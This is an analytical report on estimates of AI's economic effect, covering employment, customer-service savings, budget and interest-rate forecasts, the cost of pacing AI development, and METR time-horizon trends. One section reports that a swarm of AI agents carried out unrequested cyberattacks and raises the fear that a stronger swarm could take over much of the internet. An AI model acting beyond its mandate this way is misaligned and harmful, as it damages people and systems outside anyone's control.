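Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that scores built from conversations are also distorted because AI users don't match the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but make up 3.4% of US jobs. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match the workforce, the link between the scores and job projections weakened by 45%. The estimated effect on actual employment shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from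 zero. When they did the same with the Microsoft Copilot data that Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used in *Working with AI*, the estimate shrank by 42% and remained significant, probably because Copilot's users are more like the workforce as a whole.

Dominski and colleagues studied employment from early 2023 to mid-2026. Occupations whose exposure to AI rose more did not lose jobs overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of added exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computing job. Most of the decline came from office support and customer service, and very little came from programming, although programmers had the largest increase in exposure of any occupation. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such pattern, which is some evidence that AI caused the decline,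 but differences in remote work could explain up to half of it. An exposure score is therefore a reasonable guide to where people will try AI, but it doesn't predict well how much their work will change.

### Customer service from forecast to payroll

Customer service is the only field with a prediction, a good measurement and worldwide employment data. McKinsey predicted savings of 30 to 45% of the function's cost. BCG (2024) distinguished three figures that people often confuse: productivity gains of 30 to 40% on individual uses of AI, a short-term effect of 10 to 20% across the whole customer service function, and a long-term ambition of 60% or more among leading companies. The 15% gain in the call center study works out to a cost saving of about 9%, which is close only to BCG's short-term figure.

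Companies have announced savings targets larger than any savings measured so far. The call center operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50%. McKinsey's *Gen AI in customer care* describes adoption as uneven, with some call centers struggling to get any value from the tools.

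Global call center employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or shrunk while other office jobs kept growing.

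If call volumes had stayed flat and AI were the only cause, the 5.3% fall in employment would mean a gain of about a sixth of the low end of McKinsey's range. But the industry had been growing, so the gap between current employment and what it would otherwise have been is probably larger. If employment would have grown 3% a year (an assumption, for illustration), the gap is about 12%. That is close to the 13% labor saving the industry would reach if every agent had an assistant like the one in the call center study. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because some of the decline surely comes from chatbots that replace agents, which the study didn't test.

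The Philippines is one of the industry's main locations, and its contact centers and business service firms still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million. The new target requires growth of about 4% a year, down from 9.6% and close to the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025. The economist JC Punongbayan, who wrote the article, sees the cut partly as a correction of earlier optimism. He adds that industry totals can't isolate AI's effect because hiring might have been stronger without it.

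AI may even be sending work to the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when software handles language differences. As a precedent, Fortune cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. A shift of work to the Philippines would fit Revelio's finding that the decline started in rich countries.

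Outsourcing jobs can fall sharply for reasons other than AI, as they have in Jamaica. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing jobs fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. The head of the industry association blames low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of skilled workers. Outsourcing firms have an interest in saying that their clients don't need AI instead, but the fall is far larger than the worldwide decline, so local causes must account for most of it.

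### Why a 30% saving becomes a gain of about 1%

Workers say AI saves them about 30% of the time on the work they use it for, yet most estimates of the national gain are between 0.5 and 1.3%. Six explanations for this gap are common, and they appear here from strongest to weakest evidence.

Light use accounts for most of the loss, shrinking the gain more than tenfold. Americans use AI for so little of their work that saving about 30% of the time on that work frees only 2.3% of all hours, according to a survey of 56,000 people. Anthropic similarly found that people use Claude for a third of the computing tasks where AI could help.

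Experimenters choose **narrow tasks**, short and self-contained assignments that suit AI, and the average gain for programmers was far larger in laboratories than in companies. This explanation overlaps with light use, since people may use AI little because it doesn't help with the rest of their job. METR's programmers lost time with AI on coding work that would be ideal for it by exposure score, so some tasks that look feasible weren't worth doing with the tools of early 2025.

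**Bottlenecks elsewhere in the job** are well documented in software, where developers who worked alongside AI agents made 109% more commits but published only 20% more releases. Evidence from other kinds of work is thinner. Hazan cites a 2026 study by Workday, which sells workplace software, in which people spent 37 to 40% of the time AI saved them reviewing and correcting its output. If the workers who reported the 2.3% saving did not subtract this time, their true saving would be about 1.4%.

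**Saved time may go unused.** In one strong experiment, office workers with Copilot spent two hours less a week on email and showed no clear sign of doing more of anything else. Some workers leave their jobs altogether. In Revelio's data for middle-income countries, half of the call center workers who change jobs end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and only 10.8% reach better-paid technical work. McKinsey's forecast holds only if displaced workers are at least as productive in their next job, and lower pay suggests that many are not. A study of accountants described by Fruits and Stout is evidence against the idea that saved time goes unused. AI users in the study shifted about 9% of their hours from data entry to work such as talking to clients, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. If half of the remaining 1.4% went to productive use, the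 national gain would be 0.7%, close to what the finance executives reported for 2025.

**Delay** fits the history of technology, but there is little direct evidence of it with AI. Hazan cites the standard example, from the economic historian Paul David, of electric motors, which arrived in the 1880s but brought factories little gain until the 1920s because owners first had to rebuild the factories. Companies may be going through something similar with AI, as the J-curve predicts, but researchers haven't yet shown that early adopters' productivity dipped and then recovered.

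Measurement errors explain the least of the shrinkage. Fruits and Stout cite Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts can miss better quality and saved time. If a lawyer uses AI to write a better contract for the same fee, GDP may not change. Errors like this can easily hide a gain of 1%, and they are a big reason economists disagree about whether AI shows up in the statistics. But they can't explain the drop from 30% to 2.3%, because the 2.3% figure comes from workers' reports, not from GDP.

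### Gains that the old experiments miss

All six explanations imply that the experiments overstate AI's productivity gains. But the experiments may also understate them, because the best-known ones tested GPT-3, Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models can do much more.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about double the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

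Suppose a client gives every project to AI, pays someone to check each result, and has a professional redo the failures from scratch. If checking takes 10% as long as doing the project, the client uses 7.5% more labor than without AI when AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, and 31% less when it succeeds 41.3% of the time. An experiment testing this arrangement would have found that AI increased labor in October 2025 and greatly reduced it 13 months later.

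The index measures whether AI can finish a whole job without a person, which the early experiments could not do. It leaves out the time a professional could save by using AI on parts of a project, so a score of 2.5% didn't make AI useless in 2025. Its freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most work inside a company, because the client has already written down what is needed.

Exposure scores have also become outdated as AI has improved. Dominski and colleagues had three language models rate the same tasks against successive generations of AI. The share of tasks scoring at least 50 out of 100 rose from 8% for the first chatbots to 41% for AI agents. Replacing the 20% in Acemoglu's formula with 41%, and changing nothing else, would double his estimate to about 1.3%, though this is only a rough indication because the two scales differ. Newer models also do better in some experiments.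 Fruits and Stout describe a 2025 randomized trial in which law students using AI worked 50 to 130% faster and wrote better documents. The trial included a model built for step-by-step reasoning, which improved the substance of their legal analysis.

Adhikari notes that nobody has run a large randomized study of current models across the full range of work people use them for. METR's experience suggests such a study would be hard to run, since many developers now refuse to work without AI, even when paid. National statistics cover everyone but arrive late. The productivity figures for 2025 cover a period when the best AI agents could complete about one freelance project in 40. No official figures yet cover a quarter in which companies could use an agent that completes two in five.

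## What the choice of estimate changes for companies and governments

A company deciding this month whether to buy an AI tool can't wait for official figures. It has to pick an estimate, and two respectable estimates can lead to opposite decisions.

### One purchase, two answers

Suppose a call center employs 1,000 agents at a cost of $40 million a year, and a supplier offers it an AI assistant for $8 million a year, including training and support. McKinsey's estimate for customer care, 30 to 45%, implies savings of $12 million to $18 million a year, more than the tool costs. The 13% labor saving in the call center study is worth only $5.2 million, so the company would lose $2.8 million a year. To break even, the company needs a 20% saving, which means agents resolving 25% more issues per hour.

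The lower figure is the better guide to this purchase because McKinsey's range depends mostly on chatbots that answer customers without a human agent, and this supplier is selling an assistant for human agents.

A smaller purchase could still be profitable if the supplier charges per agent, at $8,000 a license. Less skilled and less experienced agents in the study resolved 30% more issues per hour, so they spent 23% less time on each issue. For an agent who costs $40,000 a year, that time is worth $9,200. The company would gain about $1,200 a year on each license it bought for a newcomer, but would lose most of the price of a license for one of its best agents. It would realize these savings only if it then hired fewer agents or had customers waiting.

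The company can find out which figure applies before it spends the full $8 million. Suppose its agents work in 50 teams of 20. It could randomly choose ten teams to get the assistant first while the other 40 wait. After three months, it would compare how much issues resolved per hour had changed in each group. It would also compare how often customers came back with the same problem, since agents can close more chats by closing them too early. Three months of licenses for the 200 agents would cost $400,000.

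If agents' output typically varies by about 30% around the average, comparing 200 agents with 800 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. Teammates share supervisors and shifts, so their results rise and fall together, which could widen the margin to about 7 points. A measured gain of 15% would then mean a true gain of 8 to 22%, and the company could be fairly sure that the gain falls short of the 25% it needs. With a measured gain of 22%, the true gain could be above or below 25%, but the company could give the assistant to ten more teams and compare again.

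Waiting also costs money if the tool is good. If the true saving is 30%, keeping 800 agents off the assistant for three months would forgo about $0.8 million. That is much less than losing $2.8 million every year, which a company with no comparison group might never notice. To test a chatbot instead of an assistant, the company would send it a random half of incoming questions and count how many of those customers still needed an agent within a week.

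### How companies decide in 2026

Many companies seem to buy AI before working out what value it will bring. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner of human resources executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value it had created. Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter told Peck that almost every company has seen individuals report gains that don't show up in the company's results. These are anecdotes, but they fit the surveys of executives.

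Boards are pressing chief executives to get value from their AI spending. The recruiter Jeff Christian says some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership team with people who can lead an AI transformation. Under this pressure, executives may be rewarded more for visible change than for measured savings. Banks, by contrast, are holding back because they could be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want. Apollo's Torsten Slok says companies outside technology are also pulling back because they see no payoff.

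Consultants have a different explanation, and they sell services based on it. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, argues that approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms now limit companies more than AI's abilities do, and that leaders should work out which of these rules protect something and which are just habit. Neely concedes that a company redesigning itself quickly can break controls it later needs. A staged rollout also helps with this, since a mistake would affect ten teams instead of fifty.

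Investors also use estimates of potential value. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic went into its stock market listing with a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue it could earn if every potential customer bought its products. If that figure is yearly, as such figures usually are, it exceeds McKinsey's estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion for the value of all AI. Suppliers can't normally charge customers more than a product is worth to them, so Anthropic must be counting work that McKinsey did not expect AI to do.

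### National strategies and budget forecasts

When the UK government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it. The government valued this at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. India's 2018 strategy cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to the country's annual growth by 2035. Both estimates are top-down, and the UK one assumes a level of adoption that no country has reached.

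Resultsense (2025), a business website, reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the UK's official budget forecasts, estimates AI will add 0.2 points to productivity growth by 2030. This is less than a seventh of the figure in the government's announcement. *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* reports that the OBR thinks the boost could reach 0.8 points over the next decade, but expects most of it in the second half of the decade, after the next election.

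The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, did not raise its forecast for total factor productivity growth, although the share of UK businesses using AI had doubled from 15% to 30% in two years. The evidence of AI's effect in individual industries was mixed. Output per worker in information and communication has grown 7.6% a year since late 2024, up from 1.3% in the preceding period. But output per worker in hotels and restaurants also went from falling 3.3% a year to rising 3.2%, and AI can't explain much of that. In finance, which is highly exposed to AI, output per worker grew only 0.3% a year.

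If UK productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than forecast, government borrowing could be £40 billion higher. The government meets its main budget rule by £15 billion, so a shortfall of a little under 0.2 points, about as much as the OBR expected AI to contribute, could use up that margin.

Measurement problems can be larger than AI's estimated effect on productivity. In September 2026 the UK's statistics office changed how it counts working hours, mainly to allow for holidays better. Its estimate of growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 rose from 0.4% to 1.0% a year, although output per worker hardly changed. The revision was three times as large as the OBR's estimate of AI's effect.

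Over the very long run, the effect on the government budget depends on which industries get the productivity gains. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) assumes productivity growth of 1.4% a year over 50 years, down from the 1.5% it assumed in 2024. In its main scenario, health spending rises from 8% to 13% of GDP, partly because productivity grows more slowly in health care than elsewhere. Without such cost pressures, it reaches only about 9%. AI gains confined to office work would raise tax revenue but would not make hospitals less expensive to run.

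In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included a specific assumption about AI and productivity in its main forecast for the first time in February 2026. Feng summarizes a critical analysis by the CSIS economist Philip Luck, which gives a rule of thumb: each 0.1 points of annual productivity growth changes US deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. Applied to the forecasts of AI's effect on labor productivity, the rule gives these results:

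| Forecast | Points a year | Reduction in US deficits over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | $0.3 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, official forecast | About 0.25 | About $0.75 trillion |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | 0.4 to 0.9 | $1.2 to $2.7 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | 1.5 | $4.5 trillion |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 | $5.4 trillion |

The table's estimates depend on each boost starting immediately and the rule holding for large changes, so the last two rows are rough. Even the largest saving averages only about half a trillion dollars a year. This supports the argument in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget* (Riedl, 2026) that avoiding hard budget choices would take trillions in savings every year.

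Luck thinks the recent productivity growth came from employers shedding staff they had kept on during the pandemic, and that the US government would have to borrow $2.2 trillion more over the decade if that effect ran out. He tests this explanation in three ways. Growth in hours worked slowed enough to explain the pickup, while investment did not speed up as it should in an AI boom. After adjusting for how hard companies were using their staff and equipment, the San Francisco Fed found total factor productivity growth of only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Across industries, pandemic staffing predicted productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI exposure did.

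This is good evidence against a large AI effect so far, though these tests could miss a small one. However, Bick and colleagues found faster growth in industries that use more AI.

Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reports a second $2.2 trillion figure with the opposite sign, a possible reduction in US deficits. By Luck's rule, this would take about an extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year, near the middle of the OECD's range. Bove adds that longer lives, a shrinking workforce and an AI arms race could offset some of the savings. If AI helps people live longer, for example, the government pays their pensions for longer.

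### Interest rates

Central bankers care about AI because productivity affects inflation. If wages rise 3.5% a year and output per hour rises 2%, the labor cost of each product rises about 1.5%. An extra percentage point of productivity growth would cut that to 0.5%, and a central bank could lower interest rates with less fear of inflation. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to chair the Federal Reserve, has similarly argued that AI will hold prices down.

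The argument for cutting interest rates because of AI is strong if AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, as Goldman Sachs estimates, but Acemoglu's 0.1 points would barely affect inflation. A central bank that cut rates expecting Goldman's figure and got Acemoglu's would see labor costs per unit of output rise 1.4 points a year faster than it had planned for.

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Fed, find that AI has so far raised prices enough to push up overall inflation. Data centers need memory chips and other parts faster than suppliers can make them, and software has become more expensive. They expect higher productivity to ease inflation eventually. Until then, the data center boom is a reason for higher interest rates.

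### What slowing down would cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly for two reasons. AI progress had sped up since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

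In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on better ones.

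Productivity estimates can be used to put a rough price on such delays. If AI will eventually make the economy some percentage larger, pushing the whole process back by a year loses about that percentage of one year's GDP. Taking US GDP as $30 trillion, a year's delay would cost the United States about $330 billion to $480 billion using Acemoglu's 1.1 to 1.6%, and $4.8 trillion using the 16% implied by Goldman Sachs' 2023 estimate. A six-week delay would cost about $40 billion to $55 billion using Acemoglu's range and $550 billion using the Goldman Sachs figure.

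A year's delay costs about as much as one disaster of the size Amodei describes on Acemoglu's estimate, and roughly ten times as much on Goldman Sachs' estimate. But people who expect large benefits from AI tend to expect large dangers too, because both depend on how capable it becomes. For example, Anthropic published one of the highest productivity estimates, and Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow down.

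These figures probably overstate the cost of the kind of slowdown Amodei proposes. Companies could keep adopting existing models, which they use for only a small part of their work. Most of the forecasts also predate the recent acceleration, and some assume that AI never improves, so returning to the pace of 2024 would lower them little or not at all.

But the prices leave out most of what Amodei values. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying such cures by a year would lead to deaths that productivity estimates don't include. So even if a low estimate like Acemoglu's is right, a slowdown would sacrifice little only if AI's effect on medicine is also small or slow.

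### Time to adapt

Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He says today's models are useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public time to debate how to use AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

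In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organizations will change slowly and so limit the pace of that transformation. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They favor speeding up trials and making society more resilient to AI's harms, a defense they consider the most neglected. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but object when the goal becomes protecting the status quo, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

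The small gains recorded so far support the lower estimates of AI's effect on the economy. If companies need years to turn faster tasks into more output, workers and governments have some time to prepare, although young workers in jobs exposed to AI may already have less time.

The same reasoning is much weaker for deliberate harm. A bank needs approvals, training and new procedures before it can rely on an AI agent, but a criminal attacking the bank needs none of them. Resilience would help against such attacks, but building it takes the slow institutional change that Kapoor and colleagues describe, so a slowdown and their program could work together.

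Amodei's critics mostly dispute who should set the pace and how strictly. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make AI's risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he warns about, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by asking for binding laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports his positions on state laws and companies' liability for harm, but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. On that view, a company that races to build superintelligence while encouraging rivals to match its safety practices speeds up a dangerous race and sets too low a standard for safety.

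### Competition between countries

Amodei's first argument against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The forecasts don't strongly support the economic version of this argument, that slowing down would give away the wealth AI would bring to the leading country. Filippucci and colleagues expect the same gains in the United Kingdom as in the United States, although American companies build most of the leading models. A country can buy access to a model, or download a free one, and get most of the productivity gain without training one itself.

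The case for racing is stronger where being first matters in itself, as it may in cyberattack and defense or in weapons. A country that leads in these areas for six months might do lasting damage to a rival, but productivity estimates are not evidence for or against that.

### Tenfold longer tasks, about 1% more output

Even if AI has raised US productivity by only about 1% in four years, its capabilities are improving quickly, so the small gain is not a reason to conclude that nobody needs to pace it. METR measures this progress directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase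 in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The pace of AI progress has surprised even METR's staff. In January, when the record time horizon on METR's earlier tasks was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few tasks long enough to test it.

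AI's time horizon can grow without a matching rise in output. Americans spend about 5% of their working hours using AI. If AI did all of that work instantly, output would rise by about 5%, whether its time horizon were 27 hours or 270.

AI companies can speed up their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Suppose one company's 5,000 researchers and engineers double their output, and each already produces ten times as much as the average American worker. The added output equals that of 50,000 average workers, or 0.03% of the US workforce. That gain would be too small to detect in national statistics, but it might greatly shorten the time to the next model.

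METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the margin of error as about 1.3 to 3 times and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how firm that conclusion is.

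Kapoor and colleagues doubt that progress on these tasks carries over to research as a whole. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with answers a computer can check, which AI companies can train their models on directly. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR's newest tests support their view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI's weak judgment limits how much a company can speed up research, but the company can still speed it up a great deal by automating only the parts it can check, such as writing code and running experiments.

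Rapid progress on METR's tasks is an equally poor guide to economic growth. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to tell success from failure, which most office work lacks. When a model succeeds half the time, someone still has to find and redo the failures. Adoption is also slower. The share of UK businesses using AI took two years to double, from 15% to 30%, while a time horizon growing at METR's rate would have doubled six or seven times.

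Better models should still speed up adoption, because a company has more reason to reorganize around an agent that can finish a three-day job than around one that can finish a ten-minute job. New companies can also organize around AI from the start, with no old procedures to replace. Gains will therefore probably not stay near 1%. But since 2023 output has risen by far less than AI's abilities, and anyone who forecasts output from those abilities needs to explain why that would change.
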